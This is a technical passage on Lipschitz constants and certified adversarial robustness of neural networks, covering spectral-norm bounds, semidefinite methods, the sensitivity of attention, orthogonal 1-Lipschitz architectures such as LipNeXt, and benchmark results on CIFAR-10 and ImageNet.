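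Capping each individual weight does not help if the width of the network is unlimited. Let $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) = \max(0, x)$ be the activation that replaces negative numbers with zero. A hidden layer of $N$ identical neurons, with every weight equal to 1, computes

$$\underbrace{\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \cdots + \mathrm{ReLU}(x)}_{N \text{ times}} = N\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x),$$

which has slope $N$. No weight exceeds 1, but the spectral norm of each of the two weight matrices is $\sqrt N$. The limit has to apply to whole matrices.

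If a family has a shared modulus, there are some functions that every member misses by at least a fixed amount. Suppose every member has slope at most 10, and the target is $\sin(100x)$. Between $x = 0$ and $x = \pi/200$ the target rises by 1, while a member can rise by at most 0.157, so every member misses the target by at least 0.42 at one of the two points.

Classification is less demanding, because the scores only have to change between one class and another. Dölz and colleagues make this precise for labels written as vectors with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere, so that two different labels are $\sqrt2$ apart. If $t'$ is the smallest distance between two differently labelled examples, a model that reproduces every label exactly must satisfy $\omega(t') \ge \sqrt2$, so its Lipschitz constant is at least $\sqrt2/t'$. With well-separated classes, this permits quite a small constant, but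 it is difficult to prove that a trained network has one.

### Multiplying the layers

The simplest provable bound comes from the layers $f_i(z) = \phi_i(W_i z + b_i)$. Let $\ell_i$ be the Lipschitz constant of the activation $\phi_i$. The bias cancels in the response:

$$\|f_i(z+\delta) - f_i(z)\|_2 \;\le\; \ell_i\,\|W_i(z+\delta) + b_i - W_i z - b_i\|_2 \;=\; \ell_i\,\|W_i\delta\|_2 \;\le\; \ell_i\,\|W_i\|_2\,\|\delta\|_2,$$

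where $\|W_i\|_2$ is the spectral norm. The response of one layer is the perturbation that reaches the next, so the factors multiply:

$$L \;\le\; \prod_{i=1}^{k} \ell_i\,\|W_i\|_2.$$

The constant $\ell_i$ is 1 for ReLU and $\tanh$, and about 1.13 for GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU. Earlier papers used 1 for both the sigmoid $1/(1+e^{-x})$ and the softmax, which Luo and colleagues correct to $1/4$ and $1/2$. In a network with ten sigmoid layers, this correction alone reduces the bound by a factor of $4^{10}$, about a million.

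The product gives an explicit bound for a whole family, which the compactness argument does not. If $\Theta$ contains all parameter settings with $\|W_i\|_2 \le s_i$, every ReLU network in the family has a Lipschitz constant of at most $s_1 s_2 \cdots s_k$, however large its biases. The bound still holds after retraining or fine-tuning if the weight matrices stay within these limits.

The shared Lipschitz bound grows exponentially with depth unless the per-layer limits are at most 1. For 20 layers, a limit of 1 gives a shared bound of 1, a limit of 1.5 gives about 3,300, and a limit of 2 gives about a million. Skip connections, which add a block's input to its output, increase the bound. The map $x + \phi(x)$ has a Lipschitz bound of one plus that of $\phi$, so the Lipschitz constant of 20 such blocks can reach $2^{20}$ even if every $\phi$ has constant 1.

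Finding the spectral norms takes little computation. The standard method, power iteration, multiplies a vector alternately by $W$ and its transpose until the vector lines up with the direction that $W$ stretches most. The error after $T$ rounds shrinks roughly like $(\sigma_2/\sigma_1)^T$, where $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the two largest stretching factors (singular values) of $W$. But the estimate approaches the true norm from below, so a strict certificate needs an allowance for the remaining error.

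### How loose the product is

A network with first weight matrix $\mathrm{diag}(10,\ 0.1)$ and second weight matrix $\mathrm{diag}(0.1,\ 10)$ has a true Lipschitz constant of 1, because the second layer undoes the first layer's scaling. Each matrix has spectral norm 10, so the product of the layer norms is 100. Adding a ReLU between the layers changes neither number. With a margin of 1, the certified radius is about 0.007 using the product and 0.71 using the true constant.

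The product equals the true constant only if the direction one layer stretches most is also the direction the next layer stretches most, and in this example the two directions are perpendicular. The error compounds with depth, so ten such pairs of layers would have a bound of $100^{10}$ and a true constant of 1. The bound can also differ between networks that compute the same function. Two identity matrices compute the same function as the two diagonal ones, but their bound is 1 instead of 100.

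Virmaux and Scaman's SeqLip method, as Luo and colleagues describe it, accounts for how closely the main output direction of each layer aligns with the main input direction of the next. If these directions were independent and random, and one singular value dominated each layer, then in high dimension each junction between layers would shrink the bound by a factor of about $\pi$. For ten layers, the bound would be about 30,000 times smaller. The directions in trained networks are not independent, so one cannot simply divide the bound by this factor.

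For the family defined by $\|W_i\|_2 \le s_i$, though, the product $s_1 \cdots s_k$ is the smallest Lipschitz bound that holds for every member. The family includes networks whose layers all stretch the same direction by the full $s_i$, and such a network has slope $s_1 \cdots s_k$ on inputs that keep the ReLUs active. A smaller bound therefore requires either restricting the family further or analysing its members one at a time.

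### What an exact or tighter analysis costs

A ReLU network is linear on each of many regions of input space, one for each pattern of active and inactive neurons. Its Lipschitz constant is the steepest slope on any region, and $N$ neurons allow up to $2^N$ patterns. Virmaux and Scaman proved in 2018 that computing the constant exactly is NP-hard. If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, no algorithm can do this for every network in time polynomial in the network's size. According to Luo and colleagues, Jordan and Dimakis showed in 2020 that even approximating the constant is intractable, under a common assumption about how long hard search problems take. Jordan and Dimakis also built LipMIP, which uses integer programming to compute the constant exactly for the $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ norms. Because the problem is NP-hard, LipMIP's running time can become very long on some networks.

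Semidefinite programming is a compromise between the product and the exact answer. Fazlyab and colleagues introduced it for this purpose in 2019 under the name LipSDP. When the input of a ReLU neuron changes by $a$, its output changes by some $b$ between 0 and $a$, so $b(a-b) \ge 0$. The layer product uses only the weaker fact that $|b| \le |a|$. For a network with one hidden layer, LipSDP gives each neuron a weight $\lambda_i \ge 0$ and looks for the smallest $t$ such that

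$$\|W_2 b\|_2^2 + 2\sum_i \lambda_i\, b_i(a_i - b_i) \;\le\; t\,\|\delta\|_2^2, \qquad a = W_1\delta,$$

for all vectors $\delta$ and $b$. For any change that can really occur, the sum is not negative, so $\|W_2 b\|_2^2 \le t\|\delta\|_2^2$ and the Lipschitz constant is at most $\sqrt t$. The search for the best $\lambda_i$ and $t$ is a convex problem, which computers can solve reliably at moderate sizes.

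On the diagonal example, this recovers the exact answer. With $\lambda_1 = 0.01$ and $\lambda_2 = 100$, the left-hand side equals

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 - (\delta_1 - 0.1\,b_1)^2 - (\delta_2 - 10\,b_2)^2,$$

which never exceeds $\|\delta\|_2^2$. So $t = 1$, and the bound falls from 100 to 1.

The problem takes a lot of computation to solve because its constraint involves a matrix with one row and one column for every input coordinate and hidden neuron. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so with three hidden layers of 1,000 neurons the matrix has about 37 million entries. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the inputs alone account for over 22 billion entries. The answer also holds for only one parameter setting, so each new version of the model needs a new run.

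A newer method, ECLipsE, replaces the single large problem with a series of small ones, layer by layer. Dölz and colleagues compared it with the layer product on ReLU networks that predict California house prices. They also computed the steepest slope between any two houses in the data.

| Layers and neurons per layer | Layer product | ECLipsE | Steepest slope between data points |
|---|---|---|---|
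| 3, 50 | 134 | 4.10 | 5.22 |
| 3, 100 | 372 | 4.41 | 5.17 |
| 3, 200 | 1,010 | 4.45 | 5.60 |
| 5, 100 | 9,090 | 1.99 | 1.75 |
| 5, 200 | 38,800 | 1.80 | 1.95 |
| 20, 200 | $10^{18}$ | 0.058 | 0.00000007 |

The 20-layer network failed to learn and gave nearly the same output for every house, yet its layer product is $10^{18}$. On the three-layer networks, which fitted the data well, the product is between 26 and 180 times the steepest observed slope. ECLipsE comes far closer to that slope, and took between 12 and 96 seconds on the five networks whose running times the paper reports.

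But on four of the nine networks that Dölz and colleagues tested, ECLipsE's upper bound on the Lipschitz constant is smaller than a slope between two real inputs. Any such slope is a lower bound on the constant, so those four values are invalid and cannot support a certificate, whatever the cause. Dölz and colleagues conclude that ECLipsE underestimated the constant, and note that it had relied on its faster variant, ECLipsE-Fast. A tight method is useful only if its implementation is also correct, which is easier to check for a product of norms.

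### Attention has no global modulus

The product bound works for feedforward networks because each layer multiplies its input by a fixed matrix. Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, also contain attention layers, which multiply inputs by one another. A transformer represents a text as a sequence of $n$ tokens (words or pieces of words), each with its own vector $x_i$. A basic attention layer replaces $x_i$ with a weighted average over the sequence,

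$$y_i = V\sum_{j=1}^n P_{ij}\,x_j, \qquad P_{ij} = \frac{e^{\langle A x_i,\, x_j\rangle}}{\sum_k e^{\langle A x_i,\, x_k\rangle}},$$

where $V$ and $A$ are matrices of learned parameters. How strongly a change in $x_i$ shifts the weights $P_{ij}$ depends on how large the other vectors are.

Three tokens with one coordinate each are enough to show the problem. Let $A = V = 1$ and let the tokens be $0$, $R$ and $-R$. The first output is 0, since all three weights equal $1/3$ and the average vanishes. Moving the first token from 0 to a small $\delta$ shifts weight towards $R$ and away from $-R$, and the first output becomes approximately

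$$\frac{1 + 2R^2}{3}\,\delta.$$

The slope is 67 at $R = 10$ and 6,667 at $R = 100$, so no Lipschitz constant holds for all inputs. No other modulus does either, because when $R$ is large, moving the first token by $1/R$ moves the output by about $0.58R$. The output change therefore grows with $R$ even as the perturbation shrinks, so a single attention layer with fixed parameters is not uniformly continuous on unbounded inputs. Kim and colleagues proved the general result in 2021 with a lower bound that grows like $R^2$.

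In practice the vectors are bounded. Most transformers contain normalisation layers, which rescale each token's vector before or after attention so that its length depends only on the model's parameters. In *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers*, Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025) argue that assuming bounded inputs is not a serious limitation, because a real model has finitely many possible inputs. Boundedness restores the existence of a modulus but does not show that it is small.

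For tokens of length at most $R$, Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2024), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, prove that the Lipschitz constant of a basic attention layer is at most

$$\sqrt3\,\|V\|_2\,\sqrt{\|A\|_2^2\,R^4(4n+1) + n}.$$

This grows like $\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of tokens in the text. With $\|V\|_2 = \|A\|_2 = R = 1$, it is about 39 for 100 tokens and 387 for 10,000. It also grows like $R^2$, so with $R = 10$ it is about 3,500 for 100 tokens.

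The $\sqrt n$ growth can actually occur. Suppose every token gives nearly all its attention weight to the same token $x_1$. All $n$ outputs then copy $x_1$, so moving $x_1$ by $\delta$ moves each of them by about $\delta$, and the total response has Euclidean length of about $\sqrt n\,\|\delta\|$. The growth partly reflects the choice of norm, since the largest change at any single position is only about $\|\delta\|$. Castin and colleagues prove a matching lower bound for sequence lengths up to $1 + e^{2R^2\gamma}$, where $\gamma$ depends on the eigenvalues of $A$. In the language models BERT and GPT-2, they found $R^2\gamma$ to be on the order of 100 to 1,000, so the bound covers texts of any realistic length.

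They also computed the exact local Lipschitz constant of individual attention layers on real text, using sequences of 2 to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland* and a collection of news articles, ten for each even length. The constant grew roughly like $n^{1/4}$, so it doubled when the text was 16 times as long, whereas in the worst case it would quadruple. On inputs they built to be difficult, it grew like $\sqrt n$. In pretrained GPT-2, however, the constant could grow faster than $\sqrt n$ even on real text, apparently because longer inputs also had larger token vectors. The formula still holds there, but $R$ increases with $n$.

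A model that accepts texts of any length is in effect a family of functions, one for each length $n$. If the tokens are bounded, a single modulus can cover all lengths. Castin and colleagues give such a bound, using a distance between texts that ignores their length, but it contains the factor $e^{2\|A\|_2R^2}$. Since $\gamma$ is at most $\|A\|_2$, the values measured in BERT and GPT-2 make this factor about $10^{87}$ or more.

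### Discrete tokens

An attacker who alters a text replaces whole tokens and cannot shift a word by 0.01. If the distance between two texts is the number of positions at which they differ, texts less than 1 apart are identical. Every function on texts is then continuous, and every family of such functions is uniformly equicontinuous, because $r = 1$ works for every tolerance. Under this metric, the first informative value of the modulus is $\omega(1)$, the largest change in output from replacing one token, and continuity does not bound it.

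One can instead measure distance between the token vectors, where the Lipschitz bounds above apply. A certified radius in that space protects a prediction against rewording only if it reaches the vector of some other token, because a smaller ball contains no text other than the original.

No single metric is right for every task either. Sun, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Achieving Domain-Independent Certified Robustness via Knowledge Continuity*, compare "I am happy" with "I am sad". The two sentences have the same grammatical structure but opposite sentiments, so a small distance between them suits a model that identifies sentence structure but not one that detects sentiment.

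Their proposal, knowledge continuity, takes distances from inside the model. Let $f^k(x)$ be the output of hidden layer $k$ on input $x$, and let $d_k$ be a distance on such outputs. The volatility of a labelled example $(x, y)$ is the average, over other examples $(x', y')$ from the data distribution, of

$$\frac{|\text{loss at } (x,y) - \text{loss at } (x',y')|}{d_k\bigl(f^k(x),\, f^k(x')\bigr)},$$

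where the loss measures how wrong the model's output is. Suppose an example has loss 0.1 and there are only two others, one with loss 0.3 at distance 2 and one with loss 2.1 at distance 0.5. The ratios are 0.1 and 4, so the volatility is 2.05. A model is $\varepsilon$-knowledge continuous at layer $k$ if the average volatility over all examples is below $\varepsilon$.

From this, Sun and colleagues derive a probabilistic certificate for perturbations in the hidden layer. The definition applies equally to text and images, and because it constrains the loss instead of the output, it does not force the model to be flat. It is much weaker than a modulus of continuity, though. As Sun and colleagues say, it is a statistical property that does not cover atypical inputs, and an attacker can look for those. The value also depends on the scale of the hidden layer. Multiplying the layer's output by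 10 and dividing by 10 at the next step leaves the model's predictions unchanged but makes its volatility ten times smaller. Each model in a family also has its own hidden layer, and hence its own distance between the same two texts, so equal values of $\varepsilon$ do not give two models a shared modulus.

### A transformer with an enforced bound

In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) limited the weights throughout training to test how small the Lipschitz bound on a working language model can be. Their main model has 145 million parameters and was trained to predict the next token of internet text. They chose a cap $\sigma_{\max}$ on the norm of each weight matrix and reimposed it after every training step. Every saved version from a run therefore obeys the same bound, which they could calculate before training began. A family certificate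 needs this kind of shared bound.

They also changed the architecture so that a finite bound exists. They removed the normalisation layers and divided the attention scores by the dimension $d$ instead of its square root. They replaced the usual skip connection $x + \mathrm{block}(x)$ with the weighted average

$$\frac{N-1}{N}\,x + \frac1N\,\mathrm{block}(x),$$

where $N$ is the number of layers. If each block has Lipschitz constant 1, so does this average, whereas the usual sum could double the bound at every layer.

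The calculation first bounds how large the activations (the numbers passed between layers) can become at each layer, because the slope of attention depends on the size of its inputs. It then carries a Lipschitz bound through the network, multiplying it by $\frac{N-1}{N} + \frac1N L_{\text{block}}$ at each layer. Sizes are measured in root mean square (RMS), the Euclidean length divided by the square root of the number of coordinates. The norm of a sequence is the largest RMS of any token.

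| Model | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Validation accuracy | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\sigma_{\max} = 1$ | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% | 14 |
| $\sigma_{\max} = 8$ | $10^{110}$ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% | 292 |
| $\sigma_{\max} = 16$ | $10^{264}$ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% | 160 |
| Unconstrained baseline | none | 0.7 billion | 39.4% | 148,480 |

With a bound below 10, the model correctly predicted 21.2% of tokens in held-out text, little more than half the baseline's 39.4%. To match the baseline, the model needed a bound of $10^{264}$ and four times as much training text. With perturbations and scores measured in the norms that the bound uses, a score margin of 1,000 would then certify perturbations up to about $10^{-261}$. The smallest positive number in the 32-bit format is about $10^{-45}$, so the certificate is formally valid but covers no nonzero perturbation that the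 format can represent. Even the 36.5% accuracy in the middle row, still below the baseline, needed a bound of $10^{110}$.

These numbers come from compounding across layers. With $\sigma_{\max} = 16$, an ordinary two-matrix block has a bound of about $16 \times 16/1.13 \approx 227$. In an illustrative network with 12 such blocks and $N = 12$, each block multiplies the network's bound by about 20, for a total factor of roughly $10^{16}$. Much of the remaining growth probably comes from attention, whose bound increases with the activation bound, which grows from layer to layer.

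The measured activations suggest that this worst case is far from typical. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, no activation in the $10^{264}$ model exceeded 160, whereas the baseline's largest was 148,480. The first step of the calculation, which has to allow for activations that grow at every layer, is therefore probably very pessimistic for ordinary text. This is only indirect evidence about the Lipschitz constant, because a function with small values can still change steeply, as the sine waves do. It also comes from ordinary text, not from inputs chosen to provoke large responses. Newhouse and colleagues used the simple layer-by-layer calculation and left tighter methods to later work, so the true constant may be many orders of magnitude lower. A lower value can't be used for certification until someone proves that it is a valid bound.

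Small models can achieve small bounds. A three-layer transformer with 2 million parameters, trained on Shakespeare, reached 60% accuracy with a bound below 2. Its loss of 1.29 was lower than the 1.47 of a published baseline, though according to the paper, that baseline may not have been tuned carefully.

In the paper's CIFAR-10 experiment, two plain feedforward networks had very different Lipschitz bounds even though both classified about 45% of test images correctly. The network trained with the Muon optimiser and a cap on the weight norms had a bound of 15.2. The one trained with the more common AdamW optimiser and weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step, had a bound of 7,618.8. On 2,000 test images under attack, the Muon network's accuracy fell more gradually as the attacker's $\ell_2$ budget grew. The AdamW network gave the correct class a higher average probability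 on clean images, but that probability fell quickly under attack.

The bounds are in RMS units, which makes the smaller one look weaker than it is. For 3,072 inputs and 10 outputs, converting to Euclidean length multiplies a bound by $\sqrt{10/3072} \approx 0.057$, so 15.2 becomes 0.87 and 7,618.8 becomes 435. A score margin of 1 would certify an $\ell_2$ radius of 0.82 with the first bound and 0.0016 with the second. If a family contains both networks, a shared layer-product bound must be at least as large as the second, so at this margin it certifies a radius of at most 0.0016 for every network in the family.

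The attack results match the ordering of the bounds, but they do not show that the second network is 500 times more sensitive, since its bound may be much looser. The two networks also differed in optimiser and weight constraint. In a larger sweep of 1,600 such networks and 800 small transformers, Muon matched or improved on AdamW's loss with lower bounds, so the choice of optimiser matters. Other architectures keep the bound small by design instead of capping ordinary weights.

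### Why sampled slopes are not certificates

Since proven bounds are often loose, an alternative is to estimate the modulus from data. The discrete modulus of continuity of Dölz and colleagues does this for any model that one can run, even if its weights are secret. A sampled slope can disprove a claimed upper bound, as the comparison with ECLipsE showed, but it cannot prove one, because a model can be far steeper between the sample points, like the sine wave above that is zero at every point of a net.

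Samples are least informative about small perturbations. If no two data points are closer than $q$, the discrete modulus is zero for every $t < q$ because there is no pair to compare. Two different photographs are usually much further apart than a photograph and its adversarially altered copy, so the perturbation sizes that matter most for certification tend to fall below $q$.

The estimate also rises as more pairs are compared. For a network trained on MNIST, a set of 70,000 images of handwritten digits, Dölz and colleagues estimated a Lipschitz constant of 0.179 when they compared images only within batches of ten, and 0.242, or 35% higher, when they compared all pairs. The data don't show how much higher the true constant is.

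To turn such an estimate into a certificate, one needs to know something about the model between the samples. The error bound given earlier for the sampled modulus does not supply this, because it contains the unknown modulus. A proven limit on how fast the gradient changes would be enough. If the gradient changes by at most $M$ per unit of distance, and every input lies within $h$ of a sampled point, then

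$$L \le (\text{largest sampled gradient}) + Mh.$$

If the largest sampled gradient is 5, $M = 10$ and $h = 0.05$, the bound is 5.5. But finding $M$ is the same kind of problem as finding $L$, and ReLU networks have no such $M$ because their gradients jump.

Other approaches make probabilistic assumptions. CLEVER, described by Luo and colleagues, samples gradients in a ball around one input and fits a distribution to the largest of them. It then uses the upper end of that distribution as an estimate of the local Lipschitz constant. The estimate can be too low if the samples miss a small steep region.

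Random sampling is enough to support a weaker statement. If none of 10,000 independently drawn pairs of inputs has a slope above $K$, then with 95% confidence at most about 0.03% of pairs from the same distribution have a slope that large. This guarantee does not cover adversarial perturbations, because they are not random. It also holds only for the network that was sampled, so a retrained version needs a new sample.

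## Can models be built so that they all share a small modulus?

Two constructions give a whole family a small shared modulus before anyone trains a model. The first uses only network layers that never increase the distance between two inputs. The second, randomized smoothing, replaces a classifier's output with its average over random noise added to the input. It works for any classifier, however steep.

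### Layers that never stretch distances

A layer is 1-Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than its input does. If every layer has this property, the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is at most 1 at any depth, so all such networks share the modulus $\omega(t) = t$. A margin of 1 then certifies a radius of $1/\sqrt2 \approx 0.71$.

Multiplication by a weight matrix is 1-Lipschitz when the spectral norm is at most 1, but a matrix that shrinks distances causes another problem. If each of 20 layers multiplies lengths by 0.9, differences between inputs shrink to 12% of their size by the last layer, and the margins shrink with them. Many methods therefore aim for orthogonal matrices, which satisfy $W^\top W = I$ and so preserve every length:

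$$\|Wz\|_2^2 = z^\top W^\top W z = \|z\|_2^2.$$

Orthogonal matrices also remove one cause of looseness in the layer product, because they stretch no direction more than any other.

An ordinary skip connection can double the bound, but some modified ones do not. Take a unit vector $w$ and the layer

$$x \;\mapsto\; x - 2w\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\langle w, x\rangle + b).$$

The layer leaves $x$ unchanged where the ReLU is inactive and reflects it in the hyperplane $\langle w, x\rangle = -b$ where the ReLU is active. This folds the space along that hyperplane, which never moves two points further apart. The layer is the one-neuron case of the CPL layer, one of about a dozen 1-Lipschitz designs that Brau and colleagues list.

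1-Lipschitz networks with a single output can approximate every function with slope at most 1. Brau and colleagues cite two such results, one for networks that sort small groups of numbers instead of applying ReLU, and one for 1-Lipschitz ReLU networks with skip connections. They know of no proof for functions with several outputs, such as a vector of class scores.

### Keeping the matrices orthogonal

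An ordinary gradient step changes the entries of $W$ without constraint, so it usually destroys orthogonality. The remedies act on the loss, on the parameters or on the optimiser.

Regularization adds a penalty to the loss,

$$R(W) = \frac{\beta}{2}\,\|W^\top W - I\|_F^2,$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. With $\beta$ and the learning rate both equal to $1/2$, gradient descent on this penalty alone replaces each singular value $s$ of $W$ with $s(3 - s^2)/2$. A singular value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, 0.975 and 0.9991. In real training, each step also follows the gradient of the classification loss, which pulls $W$ away again, and there is time for only a few penalty steps. The singular values therefore end up near 1, and some may exceed it. If each of 20 layers has a spectral norm of 1.05, the bound for the network is $1.05^{20} \approx 2.65$, and a certificate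 that assumed $L = 1$ would state a radius 2.65 times larger than the bound supports.

Parameterization makes the constraint exact. Training adjusts an unrestricted square matrix $\theta$, and a fixed map turns it into the orthogonal matrix that the layer uses. One such map is the matrix exponential

$$Q(\theta) = \exp(\theta - \theta^\top), \qquad \exp(A) = I + A + \tfrac12 A^2 + \tfrac16 A^3 + \cdots$$

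The matrix $A = \theta - \theta^\top$ is skew-symmetric, which means that $A^\top = -A$. Hence

$$Q^\top Q = \exp(A^\top)\exp(A) = \exp(-A)\exp(A) = I.$$

For example,

$$\theta = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 1 \\ 2 & -7 \end{pmatrix} \;\Rightarrow\; A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \;\Rightarrow\; Q \approx \begin{pmatrix} 0.54 & -0.84 \\ 0.84 & 0.54 \end{pmatrix},$$

which is a rotation by one radian. The diagonal entries 5 and $-7$ cancel, and any other $2\times2$ matrix $\theta$ also gives a rotation. In an ordinary network, unbounded weights rule out a shared modulus. Here $\theta$ may be as large as one likes, and the layer still has modulus $t$.

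The extra computation is mainly in training, because every step has to evaluate $Q$ and differentiate through it. After training, a dense layer can store $Q(\theta)$, so the finished network runs as fast as an ordinary one. Convolutions are harder to handle this way, and SOC, which extends the exponential map to them, has to compute a truncated series on every new input.

Optimization on the orthogonal matrices moves the exponential into the update rule. Let $G$ be the gradient of the loss at $W$, let $\alpha$ be the learning rate, and set

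$$S = \tfrac12\bigl(W^\top G - G^\top W\bigr), \qquad W_{\text{new}} = W\exp(-\alpha S).$$

$S$ is skew-symmetric, so $W_{\text{new}}$ is a product of two orthogonal matrices and is itself orthogonal. The formula keeps the part of the gradient that rotates $W$ and drops the part that would stretch or shrink it. The exponential matters even when the step is a pure rotation. If $S$ is the matrix $A$ in the example above and $\alpha = 0.1$, the plain step $W(I - \alpha S)$ multiplies every length by $\sqrt{1.01}$, so a thousand steps would multiply lengths by about 145.

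Another approach penalises a Lipschitz bound on the whole network. Ul Abdeen, Kekatos and Jin (2025), in *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks*, minimise the training loss plus $\eta L^2$, while a semidefinite constraint related to LipSDP ensures that $L$ is a valid Lipschitz bound. A larger $\eta$ favours robustness over accuracy. The computation needed for the semidefinite step grows with the cube of the number of neurons, so for larger networks they impose the constraint layer by layer on random low-dimensional subspaces. A matrix inequality that holds on a subspace can fail elsewhere, so certifying a network trained this way needs a further argument.

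### Training for large margins

A known Lipschitz constant is not enough for a useful certificate, because a network can classify correctly with tiny margins. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on one CIFAR-10 image. ResNet-56, an ordinary network, has a margin of 10.2, but this falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A 1-Lipschitz network certifies a radius of about 0.24 with a margin of only 0.34.

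The usual training loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the softmax gives to the correct class $y$. For 1-Lipschitz networks, a common version applies it to the modified scores

$$\frac{F(x) - m\,e_y}{t},$$

where $e_y$ is the vector with a 1 in position $y$ and zeros elsewhere. The offset $m$ lowers the correct score during training, so the network has to lead by $m$ just to draw level. A typical choice is the margin that the target radius requires, which for $L = 1$ and a radius of 0.5 is $0.5\sqrt2 \approx 0.71$.

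The temperature $t$ determines how large a margin is needed to make the loss small. With ten classes and a margin of 1 over every other class, the softmax gives the correct class a probability of 0.23. Dividing the scores by $t = 0.1$ raises the margin to 10 and the probability to 0.9996. At low temperatures, correctly classified examples therefore add little to the loss even when their margins are small, and training concentrates on examples that the network still gets wrong. Increasing the margins of correctly classified examples continues to reduce the loss appreciably at high temperatures.

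Dividing the scores by $t$ after training doesn't change any certified radius, but the scale used during training determines which network results. In *LiST*, Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) treat the temperature $t$ as part of the Lipschitz constant $L$, since dividing the scores by $t$ has the same effect as multiplying $L$ by $1/t$. They trained small CIFAR-10 networks with different values of $L$ and averaged each result over three runs. The attack in the last column is AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks.

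| $L$ in training | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Correct under attack at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.1% | 55.9% | 47.5% |
| 4 | 78.2% | 62.1% | 51.8% |
| 16 | 85.5% | 47.2% | 46.1% |
| 32 | 86.7% | 30.8% | 41.9% |
| 128 | 88.6% | 0.8% | 32.8% |
| No constraint | 93.0% | none | 0.3% |

Clean accuracy is accuracy on unaltered images. A perturbation of size 36/255, about 0.14, is enough to change one colour value by 36 of its 255 steps. Clean accuracy rises with $L$, but certified accuracy is highest at $L = 4$. At $L = 1$ the network misclassifies too many images for its robustness to compensate. At $L = 128$ a certificate at 36/255 requires a margin of 25.6, which almost no image reaches. That network still resists attacks far better than the unconstrained one, so it is much more robust than its few certificates suggest.

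The LiST method adjusts $L$ automatically after each pass through the data until the network's predicted probabilities match how often it is right. $L$ settled near 34.7, which gave 86.6% clean accuracy and 34.5% certified accuracy. Adding an offset of 3 lowered clean accuracy to 76.9% and raised certified accuracy to 63.1%, so a user who wants larger certified radii still has to add an offset.

Networks trained this way have different Lipschitz constants, but they can still share a modulus. Dividing each network's scores by its own proven $L$ gives every network the modulus $t$ without changing any predictions or radii. A steep network then no longer reduces the radii of the others, although this requires a proven bound for each network.

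### LipNeXt

In January 2026, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, scaled 1-Lipschitz image classifiers to 1 and 2 billion parameters. Their network represents an image as a grid of positions with a list of numbers, the channels, at each position. A block of the network

1. adds a learned constant to each position;
2. multiplies the channels by an orthogonal matrix $R$;
3. moves one sixteenth of the channels one position to the left, and the same share to the right, up and down;
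4. multiplies the channels by $R^\top$, then by a second orthogonal matrix $M$, and adds a bias;
5. takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels.

None of these steps can increase the distance between two inputs. The shifts only rearrange numbers, because values pushed off one edge of the grid return at the opposite edge. They replace the usual convolutions, which combine neighbouring positions with learned weights. Hu and colleagues prove that a single-channel convolution with this wrap-around preserves all distances only if its kernel has exactly one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or $-1$, which makes it a shift, possibly with a change of sign. Removing all the shifts lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 85.0% to 62.2%.

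Training uses the update $W\exp(-\alpha S)$ with a shortcut. Large networks take small steps, so a few terms of the exponential series are enough. For the smallest steps the method stops at $I + A + \frac12A^2$, where $A$ now stands for the skew-symmetric matrix in the exponent. The result is not quite orthogonal:

$$\bigl(I + A + \tfrac12A^2\bigr)^\top\bigl(I + A + \tfrac12A^2\bigr) = I + \tfrac14A^4.$$

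Since $A^4$ has no negative eigenvalues, this error can only lengthen vectors. The increase is less than one part in a million per step at the step sizes where the method uses the short series. To stop the errors from accumulating, the method replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one after every pass through the data.

The table compares LipNeXt with earlier Lipschitz networks on CIFAR-10. The three radii are about 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42. The models in the last two rows were also trained on images from a generative model.

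| Model | Parameters | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | At 72/255 | At 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL | 136 million | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| LiResNet | 83 million | 81.0% | 69.8% | 56.3% | 42.9% |
| BRONet | 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 64 million | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRONet, extra images | 68 million | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
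| LipNeXt, extra images | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

At similar size and without extra images, LipNeXt leads BRONet by 0.6 to 3.4 points at the three radii. Quadrupling LipNeXt's size improved clean accuracy but lowered certified accuracy at the two larger radii, which Hu and colleagues attribute to overfitting on a small data set. Extra images helped more, adding about 12 points to BRONet's certified accuracy at the largest radius. Brau and colleagues describe other work in which doubling the CIFAR-10 training set added about 5% to certified robust accuracy.

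On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Hu and colleagues trained separate networks for the radii 36/255 and 1.

| Model | Parameters | Clean / certified at 36/255 | Clean / certified at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 45.6% / 35.0% | 18.8% / 14.2% |
| BRONet | 86 million | 49.3% / 37.6% | not reported |
| BRONet, extra images | 86 million | 52.3% / 40.7% | not reported |
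| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 55.9% / 40.3% | 40.2% / 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0% / 41.2% | 41.0% / 22.4% |

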